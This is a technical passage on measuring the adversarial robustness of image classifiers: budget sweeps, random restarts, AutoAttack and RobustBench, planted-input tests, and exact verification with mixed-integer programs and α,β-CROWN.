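PROSAC's p-values also generally rise with the budget, and those for the NES attack in the paper's first version rise at every step. Liu and colleagues say that the budget has a "clear linear relationship" with safety, and give this as a reason for not treating it as one of the attacker's settings. But the p-value can't be linear over a wide range of budgets. Even if the success rate rose linearly, the p-value would stay near zero, climb steeply over a short range of budgets, where chance affects the verdict most, and then remain at 1.

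The clearest documented reversal comes from Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. They limited the ℓ1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values, and then added a cap on how far any single value could move. A looser cap permits everything that a tighter one does, so the sets are nested just as they are in a budget sweep. They attacked a ViT-B/16 with APGD-L1, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on 800 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly:

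| Cap on each colour value | Images broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 538 | 67.25% |
| 32/255 | 630 | 78.75% |
| none | 508 | 63.50% |

All 630 altered images from the middle row also satisfy the rules of the last row. The worst-case risk without a cap is therefore at least 78.75% on these images, and the attack missed at least 122 failures. This gap is far too large to come from borderline images whose outcomes happened to differ. The attack ran for 100 steps from one starting point. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to limited computation, since changing the constraint changes the optimization landscape.

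They examined a smaller reversal more closely, using a ResNet-50 and 700 images. After one run, the success rate was 92.71% with a cap of 64/255 and 88.71% without a cap. After five runs, keeping the result with the highest loss for each image, the rates were 94.43% and 92.43%. The extra runs halved the gap. After all five, the attack had succeeded on 18 images only with the cap and on 4 only without it. An imbalance this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

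This experiment differs from an ordinary budget sweep in two ways. Shirian and colleagues varied the cap and kept the ℓ1 budget fixed. They also used each attack's original code for the uncapped runs but a new projection for the capped ones. The capped attack might therefore have had some advantage unrelated to the size of the set. Neither difference affects the lower bound, because the 630 altered images exist and anyone can check them.

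### Keeping earlier successes

The most direct remedy is to follow the proof by testing the budgets from smallest to largest and keeping every success, so that an image that broke at 4/255 also counts as broken at 8/255. For images that have not yet broken, the evaluators start the next search from the best altered image found so far, which the larger budget also permits. The number of successes then cannot fall as the budget grows, and neither can the p-value.

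On the ResNet-50, attacks succeeded on 665 of the 700 images under at least one of the two conditions. Counting the successes from the capped runs toward the uncapped success rate would have raised it from 92.43% to 95.0% without any further attacks.

This remedy changes what the sweep measures, because images at larger budgets have been attacked more times. Suppose the same 40 images are borderline at both budgets in the worked sweep. By the larger budget, each has had two chances to break, so the probability that it has broken is 0.75. The expected count there is 61 + 30 = 91, compared with 81 for a single fresh run. Most of the apparent rise from 80 to 91 therefore comes from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. Adding smaller budgets to the sweep would raise the count further.

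The extra attempts are acceptable when testing a safety claim, because every success is real and an attacker could make the same attempts. When comparing budgets, evaluators should give the smaller budget as many attempts as the larger one.

The loss has many separate peaks, so an attack that starts from the previous result may stay on the same peak even if the larger budget has brought a higher one within reach. It is safer to also run a search from a new random start and keep the better result.

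### Attacks that look for the smallest failing change

Another approach is to use a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image and returns the size of the change it finds, d. The image counts as broken at every budget of at least d, so the measured success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. If three images have d values of 2, 5 and 9 on the 0–255 scale, one is broken at a budget of 4, two at a budget of 8 and all three at a budget of 10. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that evaluators can read off the accuracy at any budget without running the attack again.

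*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several such attacks, taking the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image, and compares the results with AutoAttack's. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so drawing its curve meant running it at ten budgets per model and joining the points with straight lines. It used up to 7,566 queries for a single budget, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. The combined attacks produced a whole ℓ2 curve with 4,000 queries per image. On 12 of the 13 models set aside for testing, this curve was at least as close to the best available estimate as AutoAttack's.

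A full curve also shows whether a ranking depends on the chosen budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Such crossings differ from the reversals discussed so far, because one model can overtake another even when neither model's curve shows the success rate falling as the budget grows.

A curve that never falls can still be wrong. The distance d is the size of a failing change that the attack found, so it is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. If the attack returns 9 for an image that can be made to fail at 5, the curve overstates robustness at every budget between 5 and 9. Many of the attacks that Scionis and colleagues use start from random points, so a second run with other seeds would give another rising curve, which might be on the other side of the pass mark at the budget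 that matters. They also compare each attack only with the best result from the attacks they tried, and the true minimum may be lower.

A minimum-norm attack guarantees that the success rate won't fall as the budget grows only when the budget is measured in the norm that the attack minimises. Shirian and colleagues ran a minimum-norm ℓ1 attack on the ResNet-50 and found a higher success rate with the 64/255 cap (95.00%) than without it (90.29%), because they had to rerun the attack when the cap changed.

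Carlini and colleagues suggest using a fixed-budget attack such as PGD to estimate the smallest change that makes a model fail, by binary search over budgets. If the attack fails at 8, the next budget is 12, and if it succeeds there, the next is 10. This saves computation, but it assumes that an attack that fails at 8 would also fail at 4. If the attack fails on an image at 8 by bad luck but would have succeeded at 4, the search moves upwards and misses the smaller change.

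### Averaging over seeds and sharing them

Evaluators can also reduce the noise without changing the attack. In the first version of PROSAC, Liu and colleagues averaged the results of Square Attack over 10 seeds. Doing the same at both budgets in the worked sweep would reduce the chance of a falling success rate from 37% to 23%, and the chance of failing the smaller budget and passing the larger from 19% to 8%. The improvement is modest because the true success rates differ by only one image in 1,000. Reducing the chance of a fall to around 1% would take about 100 seeds per budget.

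Averaging smooths the curve, but it can't correct an attack that searches large regions badly. Such an attack's average success rate falls as the budget grows, and using more seeds only makes the estimate of that fall more precise. The evaluators could instead count an image as broken if any of the same ten runs broke it. In the worked sweep, the counts would then usually be 100 and 101, they would be in the wrong order less than once in 1,000 sweeps, and the model would fail at both budgets.

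The evaluators use the same seed for an image at every budget, which takes no extra computation, in the hope that chance will affect all budgets equally. If each borderline image always had the same outcome at the smaller and larger budgets, the second count in the worked sweep would always be exactly one higher than the first.

Real attacks don't keep the randomness this constant. The range of PGD's random starting offset grows with the budget (Sheatsley, Pauley et al., 2022, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*), so the same seed that shifts a value by +2 at a budget of 4 shifts it by +4 at a budget of 8. The two searches start from different images, follow different gradients and may reach different local maxima of the loss. In Square Attack, the same seed proposes the same squares at first, but the search may accept a square at one budget and reject it at another, and after that the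 two searches are modifying different images.

Shirian and colleagues used seeds that did not depend on the cap and still measured the 15-point fall on the ViT-B/16. Sharing seeds also doesn't make any single point on the curve more accurate. Unlucky seeds can make the model look more robust than it is at every budget, and the error won't be visible in the smooth curve.

### Naming the largest budget that passes

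The error level ζ limits the chance of a false pass at one budget chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a claim about the largest budget at which the model passed in a sweep, because a sweep over ten budgets gives an unsafe model ten chances to pass.

Suppose the attack's true risk is just above 10% at all ten budgets, so that every pass is false. PROSAC's formula passes the model about 1.8% of the time at each budget. With a new set of 1,000 images for each budget, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰, or about 16%. An exact test with the full 5% false-pass rate at each budget would give at least one false pass in up to 40% of sweeps.

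Sweeps normally reuse the same images, which makes the results at different budgets more alike and reduces the problem by an amount that depends on the attack. If a fifth of all images break with probability 0.5 and the rest never break, the chance of at least one false pass is still about 12%, more than twice the level the evaluators agreed to accept.

The inflation is worst when the curve is flat near the threshold. If the risk rises steeply, only the first unsafe budget has a realistic chance of passing. At a risk of 11%, for example, a model passes about 0.1% of the time.

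One solution is the Bonferroni correction. With ten budgets, it would require a p-value of 0.005 or less at each, which lowers the pass mark from 80 broken images to somewhere between 70 and 75. A better solution needs no correction:

1. Before the sweep, list the budgets from smallest to largest.
2. Test each in turn at the full error level ζ.
3. Stop at the first failure, and claim only the budgets that passed before it.

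To see why this works, let ε* be the smallest budget on the list at which the model is truly unsafe. Any false claim must include ε* or a larger budget. Because the test stops at the first failure, the evaluators can make such a claim only if the model passes at ε*, which happens with probability at most ζ. The argument holds for any number of budgets, whether or not the evaluators reuse the same images, and even if the attack's true risk falls somewhere along the list. Statisticians call this procedure fixed-sequence testing, and *Learn then Test* includes it among its methods for testing many settings.

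An evaluator who starts at the largest budget and works down until the model passes will report the largest passing budget, with the inflated error rate. This mistake is easy to make because working down can save computation when a model is robust.

Testing from the smallest budget up causes more false fails, because one unlucky result at a small budget ends the test. In the worked sweep, where the model is safe at both budgets, it fails at the first about 44% of the time, and the evaluators can then claim nothing. If the true risk were 8% at many consecutive budgets, the model would pass each one about 53% of the time and, if the results were independent, all of the first three only about 15% of the time. A short list of widely spaced budgets is therefore better than a fine grid.

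If evaluators keep earlier successes or use a minimum-norm attack, the success counts can't fall as the budget grows, so no budget can pass after a smaller one has failed. The largest passing budget is therefore also the last one before the first failure. The extra attempts at larger budgets then make the test harder to pass without weakening the guarantee.

In the first version of PROSAC, Liu and colleagues read ranges of safe budgets off their plots, such as below about 0.027 (nearly 7/255) for a ResNet-34. Fixed-sequence testing justifies such a claim for the budgets they tested if the range ends where the p-value first rises above ζ and they would have stopped there whatever the later p-values were. It doesn't justify the claim for budgets between the tested ones, because the attack's success rate could be higher there than at the tested budgets on either side.

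## Random restarts: from the logit pairing defences of 2018 to AutoAttack

Even at a fixed budget, robust accuracy depends on how hard the attacker searches. In 2018, a group of defences called logit pairing seemed to make image classifiers much more robust. Within months, other researchers attacked such classifiers at the same budgets but with more steps and starting points, and the robust accuracy of several classifiers fell to 5% or less.

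### The logit pairing defences

A classifier gives each label a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained classifiers to produce similar logits for pairs of images. In adversarial logit pairing (ALP), each pair consists of a training image x and an attacked copy x̃, and training minimises

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ L( f(x_i), f(x̃_i) )

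J is the ordinary loss from adversarial training on a batch of m images, f(x) is the vector of logits, L is the squared distance between two sets of logits, and λ is the penalty's weight. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither needs attacks during training, so both take far less computation than adversarial training.

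On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, the ALP model appeared much more robust than one trained with adversarial training alone, classifying 27.9% of images correctly under attack compared with 3.9%. Logit squeezing also appeared robust on MNIST, reaching 86.4% accuracy under attack without any adversarial training.

The ImageNet attacks used at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, too few to cross the permitted range, which is 32/255 wide. Kannan and colleagues noted that nobody had certified their defences and that later attacks might work against them.

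Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the wrong label chosen by the attacker on 98.6% of images. They report no restarts, so running more steps was enough to defeat this model.

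However, the 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The difference between the two figures therefore can't be attributed to the longer attack alone.

### Separating steps from restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, made a cleaner comparison by attacking each network several times with different settings. They trained their own MNIST models and used 1,000 test images and an ℓ∞ budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. The default attack took 40 steps of size 2.55, and the stronger one took 200 steps of size 50. These were the robust accuracies:

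| Training method | No attack | Default, 1 run | Stronger, 1 run | Stronger, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, better step settings lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. On CIFAR-10, most of the drop came from better step settings, which lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 runs then lowered it to 1.7%. The accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6%, and here all three figures are for the same network.

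Restarts helped because the defences had distorted the loss surface. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images along two random directions and found many local peaks. PGD climbs towards a nearby peak, which may be too low to change the label. On some images, only a few of 10,000 starting points led to a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. Above that loss, the correct label has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine digits must be more likely.

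Mądry and colleagues found that the losses from different starting points clustered closely, without outliers. Mosbach and colleagues showed that this doesn't hold for every network, so the result of one run may not predict the result of the next. If each run has a 0.0003 probability of breaking an image, 10,000 runs will break it about 95% of the time, but ten runs will break it only 0.3% of the time. For an image that never breaks, 10,000 runs of 200 steps require two million gradient computations.

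Restarts also changed the results for adversarial training, which provided real robustness. Subtracting each robust accuracy from the accuracy without an attack gives about 37 broken images out of 1,000 for one run of the default attack, 62 for one run of the stronger attack and 109 after 10,000 runs. At a 10% risk threshold, a model passes PROSAC with at most 80 broken images, so this model would pass after either single run but fail after 10,000.

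Of the two adversarially trained models, the one with ALP was 1.1 points ahead after one run of the stronger attack but 2.3 points behind after 10,000 runs. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may add some robustness, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. They could not tell whether the advantage that remained in some experiments was real or another effect of the distorted loss surface.

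### The adversarially pretrained CIFAR-10 model

More attack steps don't always expose the weaknesses that random restarts can find. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a downsampled version of ImageNet and then briefly on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for a network without pretraining. With 100 steps and no restarts, the pretrained network's accuracy fell only slightly, to 57.2%.

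Mosbach then tested the model independently with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and robust accuracy fell to 52.9%. A researcher who had increased only the number of steps would have concluded that the attack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Mosbach used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. If those images were drawn at random and the earlier figures came from the whole set, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. The fall of 4.3 points is unlikely to come from sampling alone, but the effect of the restarts could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 7.2 points. Reporting a single run on the same 1,000 images would have removed most of this uncertainty.

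Hendrycks and colleagues compared the pretrained network's 52.9% with the 45.8% of the network without pretraining and still found an advantage of 7.1 points. This comparison is unfavourable to their own method, because the network without pretraining had faced only the weaker attack.

On another CIFAR-10 classifier, which Mądry and colleagues had released, adding steps lowered robust accuracy almost as much as adding restarts. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) report robust accuracy of 47.04% against one 20-step run of PGD, 45.29% against one 100-step run and 45.21% against 20-step PGD with ten restarts. Their own attack draws a separate random step size for every colour value at every step. Robust accuracy against its 20-step version was 45.92%, so the extra randomness lowered accuracy by more than a point without additional steps.

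### Gradient masking and seed noise

Mosbach and colleagues treat the distorted loss surface as a case of gradient masking. Inputs that fool the model still exist, but the gradients rarely lead to them. The resulting low success rate can look like the effect of an unlucky seed. Averaging over many seeds corrects for bad luck but not for masking, which makes nearly every run overestimate robustness.

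Repeating the attack with several seeds measures the noise but can't rule out masking. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 400 break in every run, 50 break in 10% of runs, 50 break in 0.1% of runs and 500 never break. Single runs give a robust accuracy of about 59.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The evaluators might report this as a precise result, although enough restarts would break half of the images.

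Restarts expose this error. Carlini and colleagues say that earlier work found at least 10 random starting points effective. In this example, ten runs lower robust accuracy to 56.7%, which reveals a problem but misses most of it. Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. The pretrained CIFAR-10 model shows that an attack can pass that check and still need restarts.

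Another check is to enlarge the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. An attacker with no limit can always succeed, so an attack whose success rate levels off below 100% must be faulty. Reaching 100% doesn't prove that the attack is reliable, because it can still miss adversarial examples at the budget of interest.

Evaluators can also try an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. It has less information than a gradient-based attack, so it should do worse, both on average and on nearly every image. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying random noise on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples.

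Mosbach and colleagues' results show how this check can miss masking. They used SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. Against logit squeezing on MNIST, SPSA lowered robust accuracy to 54.1% and default PGD only to 70.6%, so the check correctly signalled masking. But one run of the stronger PGD reached 39.0%, so comparing SPSA with that attack would not have signalled masking, even though further restarts lowered accuracy to 5.0%.

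### Planting a known failing input

All these checks look for signs of a weak attack without knowing what it should have found. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test in which the evaluators know that a failing input exists, because they put it there. For each image, the test has four steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and one or more points on its edge.
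2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the original image and the inner points from the edge points.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Each edge point is then a permitted change that alters the prediction.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any failing input.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also sample about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random points succeed almost as often as the attack, the planted inputs are too easy to find and the test shows little about the attack.

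Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. For one of these two, the original attack found a failing input on only 4% of the modified networks. The evaluation code did not freeze the network's normalisation statistics, so the model changed while the attack was running, and using more seeds would not have fixed this. After the team corrected the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

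The two evaluations that passed the test were also faulty. In one, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked but moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. The modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so this bug didn't affect the test.

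An attack must therefore pass the test for the evaluation to be trustworthy, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is. Failing is also inconclusive if the evaluators make the planted input much harder to find than adversarial inputs in the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, or if random points do nearly as well, the evaluators should distrust the attack.

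### AutoAttack

Many of these faults came from evaluators choosing weak settings for their own attacks. Croce and Hein removed most of that choice with AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks whose settings stay the same for all models, datasets and norms:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
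- **APGD-DLR** does the same with a loss based on differences between logits.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail.
- **Square Attack** changes random squares and uses no gradients.

The two APGD attacks differ because cross-entropy can hide gradients. If a network's logits are very large, the probability of the correct label rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

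DLR = −( z_y − max z_i over i ≠ y ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is positive when the model is wrong. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves it unchanged, so a network can't hide its gradients from this loss simply by scaling up its outputs.

Three of the four attacks use randomness even when run once. Both versions of APGD start at random points within the budget, and Square Attack makes random proposals throughout. FAB starts its first run at the original image and uses random starting points only for restarts. APGD-CE has no random restarts, so most of AutoAttack's strength comes from combining different attacks rather than repeating one.

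AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, one attack breaks 400 of them, and another breaks 380, including 100 that the first missed. Together they break 500, so robust accuracy is 50%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image method for any set of attacks, because attacks with similar average success may break different images.

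The components of AutoAttack can give very different results. For one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, robust accuracy was 32.32% against the original PGD attack, 8.16% against APGD and 0.71% against FAB.

### Seed variation on RobustBench

RobustBench tests every CIFAR-10 model in its ℓ∞ ranking with AutoAttack at 8/255, so a developer can't improve a model's position by choosing a weaker attack or a smaller perturbation budget.

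The seed had little effect on the ResNet-18 in the opening section. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.010 percentage points, about a sixtieth of the error from sampling the test images. For a classifier with robust accuracy near 50% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error from sampling is 0.5 points.

The order of two models depends more on the number of images on which they differ. Suppose two classifiers have robust accuracies of 60.4% and 60.0% on those 10,000 images, and attacks break only the second model on 520 images and only the first on 480. The gap is 40 images, with a standard error of about 32, so a new set of test images could easily reverse the order. If changing the seed affects the results as little as it did for the ResNet-18, it will move each model's count of robust images by about one and almost never reverse the order. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 points,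 however, would be within the range of seed noise.

The small spread shows that AutoAttack is repeatable on that model, but not that it finds nearly all the failing inputs. Its settings are fixed, so it doesn't adapt to a new defence. Zimmermann and colleagues found that attacks from AutoAttack's collection drastically lowered the measured robustness of two defences yet still failed the planted-input test for both, so stronger attacks on those defences may well exist.

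RobustBench allows for this by listing two figures for each model, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which is the lowest any accepted attack has reached. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used the ranking, which then held more than 120 defences, to test a program that assembles new combinations from AutoAttack's components.

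*VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, with AutoAttack as its test. The paper adds the missing comparison with ordinary models and finds that robust classifiers remain substantially less accurate on unaltered images, although the gap has narrowed. AutoAttack isn't the strongest attack on every model. For example, the combined minimum-norm attacks of Scionis and colleagues usually did at least as well on ℓ2 curves.

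### Why restart counts make figures incomparable

Taking the worst result over restarts can only lower robust accuracy. If the n test images have per-input success probabilities p_i, the expected robust accuracy after K runs is the average chance that every run fails:

(1/n) · Σ (1 − p_i)^K

The sum covers the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Every term either shrinks as K grows or, if p_i is 0 or 1, stays the same after the first run. The example with 1,000 images, in which 50 break in 10% of runs and 50 in 0.1%, gives these figures:

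| Runs per image | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% |
| 10 | 56.7% |
| 100 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% |

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the result by about two to three points. An evaluator who stopped at 100 runs would have no sign that the figure was close to its limit. Even if the figure stopped falling, only a verified bound could prove that it had reached its limit, because some images might have even smaller success probabilities.

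Now suppose a second model has a robust accuracy of 57%, and the attack either always succeeds or always fails on each image. Restarts then leave its robust accuracy unchanged. The second model ranks below the first after one run on each, and above it after ten. A paper that runs the attack once on the first model and 100 times on the second will wrongly rank the first higher.

Worst results over repeated runs are also not comparable with averages. Chiang and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the number of steps, averaging 8 trials for each CIFAR-10 point. Taking the worst result for each image over the same 8 trials would give a lower accuracy, so a paper has to state which of the two it reports.

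### Recent reporting practice

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that evaluations with many steps were standard but evaluations with random restarts were not. More recent papers vary in how they report random variation. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, used PGD and AutoAttack as established baselines. They report their main results as single success rates, such as 84.98% for one CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 1/255, without a measure of spread. The second decimal place represents one image in 10,000, and the sampling error is too large to support that precision in a claim about images in general.

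Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, reports running PGD from one random point, with no further restarts. The attacks alter what simulated robots observe as they move across a grid. With Ahmed's best training method, 77.5% ± 6.0% of robots reached their goals under the most damaging attack setting.

The ± 6.0% comes from training the system with three different seeds, so it measures how much the training method's results vary. It doesn't show how much the result for one trained system would change if the attack started from a different point. Measuring that would require repeating the attack on the same system with new attack seeds. Also reporting the worst result over those runs would show whether one starting point had been enough.

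## Exact verification of small networks compared with attack results

Repeating an attack with new seeds shows how much its results vary, but not how many failing inputs every run missed. For a small network, a program called a verifier can identify those inputs. Given enough time, it either proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction on an image or finds a change that does. Its answer doesn't depend on a seed.

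### A network solved by hand

Consider a classifier with one input value and two labels. The attacker changes the input by δ, and the budget is 1, so δ can range from −1 to 1. The network has two ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one:

m(δ) = 0.5 + ReLU(δ) − 4 · ReLU(δ − 0.6)

The model is wrong when the margin is negative. For δ below 0, both ReLUs output zero and the margin stays at 0.5. Between 0 and 0.6, only the first ReLU is on, and the margin rises to 1.1. Above 0.6, both are on and the margin is 2.9 − 3δ, which falls to −0.1 at δ = 1. The exact worst-case margin is therefore −0.1, and the model is wrong for any δ above about 0.967.

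PGD with small steps moves towards a lower margin, and its starting point determines where it ends:

| Random start | Share of starts | End point | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | the start itself, because the gradient is zero | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 30% | about 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 20% | 1 | −0.1 |

Each restart has a 20% chance of succeeding on a given input, so ten restarts all fail about 11% of the time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that on real networks too, a restart's chance of success is the share of the permitted region from which gradient steps lead to a failing input.

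At a budget of 0.9, the lowest margin is 0.2, so the model is safe and no attack can find a failure. An unlucky attack at a budget of 1 also finds no failure, but the exact calculation shows that one exists.

### From an image to a mixed-integer program

The calculation was easy because each ReLU is either on or off, and the margin is a straight line once we know which. A mixed-integer program applies this idea to larger networks. It is a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, which always lies between l and u, and output h. If l is negative and u is positive, the program adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

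h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The first and third constraints force h to be 0 when a is 0, and the second and fourth force h to equal z when a is 1. Further constraints keep every colour value within ε of the original. The solver searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints and gives a wrong label the highest score. If it proves that none exists, no change within ε can make the network misclassify the image.

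A network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k on–off patterns, but many ReLUs can't switch within the perturbation budget and need no extra variable. In one MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs could switch on an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In a network with the same architecture but different training, about 546 could switch, and verification took 136 seconds.

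### Bound propagation and branching

The verifier α,β-CROWN handles larger networks by first calculating a quick bound and splitting the problem only where that bound is too weak. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes its main method. For each ReLU that could be on or off within the budget, the method places one straight line above the ReLU function and one below it. The margin then lies above a linear function of the input, and a simple formula gives the minimum of that function within the budget. If the minimum is positive, the image is safe within that budget.

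In the hand-worked network at a budget of 0.9, the second ReLU lies below the line (δ + 0.9)/6, and the first lies above αδ for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting both lines gives

m(δ) ≥ −0.1 + (α − 2/3)δ

The best choice, α = 2/3, gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin. The true minimum is 0.2, so the model is safe, but a negative lower bound can't prove it. The verifier therefore branches on the second ReLU. If that ReLU is off, the margin is at least 0.5. If it is on, the margin is 2.9 − 3δ, which is at least 0.2. Both bounds are positive, which proves that the model is safe.

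On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting any case whose bound is still negative. It uses gradient ascent to tune the slopes α and multipliers β that bring the conditions from earlier splits into the bound. Any α between 0 and 1 and any non-negative β give a valid bound, so poor tuning can leave an image undecided but can't produce a false proof.

### Safe, failing and undecided images

Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The failing images below include those the model misclassifies without an attack. ε is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

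| Network | ε | Proved safe | Failing | Undecided | Failing images found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 9,562 | 438 | 0 | 411 |
| Same architecture and method, trained for a larger budget | 0.4 | 5,102 | 4,898 | 0 | 3,922 |
| Same architecture, adversarial training | 0.1 | 9,279 | 421 | 300 | 410 |
| One hidden layer, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 6,919 | 1,436 | 1,645 | 1,151 |

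True robust accuracy on these images is at least the share proved safe and at most the share not known to fail. For the last network, it is between 69.19% and 85.64%. PGD alone gives 88.49%, which is too high even if all the undecided images are safe.

These results also show that an attack can't reveal how many failing images it missed. PGD missed 27 on the first network and 976 on the second, but the PGD figures alone don't show on which network it missed more. The second network misclassified 2,613 images without an attack, and an attack could break another 2,285. PGD missed 43% of those 2,285.

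An image left undecided at the time limit isn't necessarily close to failing. In one network with only 500 ReLUs, about 298 could switch between active and inactive under the allowed perturbations of an average image, and verification left 16.45% of images undecided. Verification of a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero, the undecided share fell to 3.23%, while the error rate without an attack rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

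### When the interval settles a threshold claim

Suppose the requirement is a worst-case risk of at most 10%, counting only images that the model first classified correctly. The adversarially trained network misclassified 96 images without an attack. Its worst-case risk on the test set is therefore between 3.25% and 6.25%, so it meets the requirement even if an attack can succeed on all 300 undecided images. If the threshold were 5%, these bounds would not show whether the network meets it.

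The network with one hidden layer misclassified 418 images at the start, and its risk is between 10.18% and 26.63%. It fails the requirement even if all 1,645 undecided images are robust. PGD broke only 7.33% of the images, so an evaluator who relied on it would have passed this network.

These verdicts apply to the 10,000 test images, so evaluators still have to allow for sampling error when making a claim about images in general. A count of 1,018 broken images is too close to 1,000 to show that the risk in the population exceeds 10%. To support a pass, evaluators can count every undecided image as failing and apply the exact binomial test. For the adversarially trained network, 625 failures out of 10,000 give a p-value far below 0.05. This test covers the stricter worst-case risk that Bates and colleagues considered hard to compute, so a pass applies to every attack within the budget, with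 any seed and any number of restarts.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for July 2026. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%).

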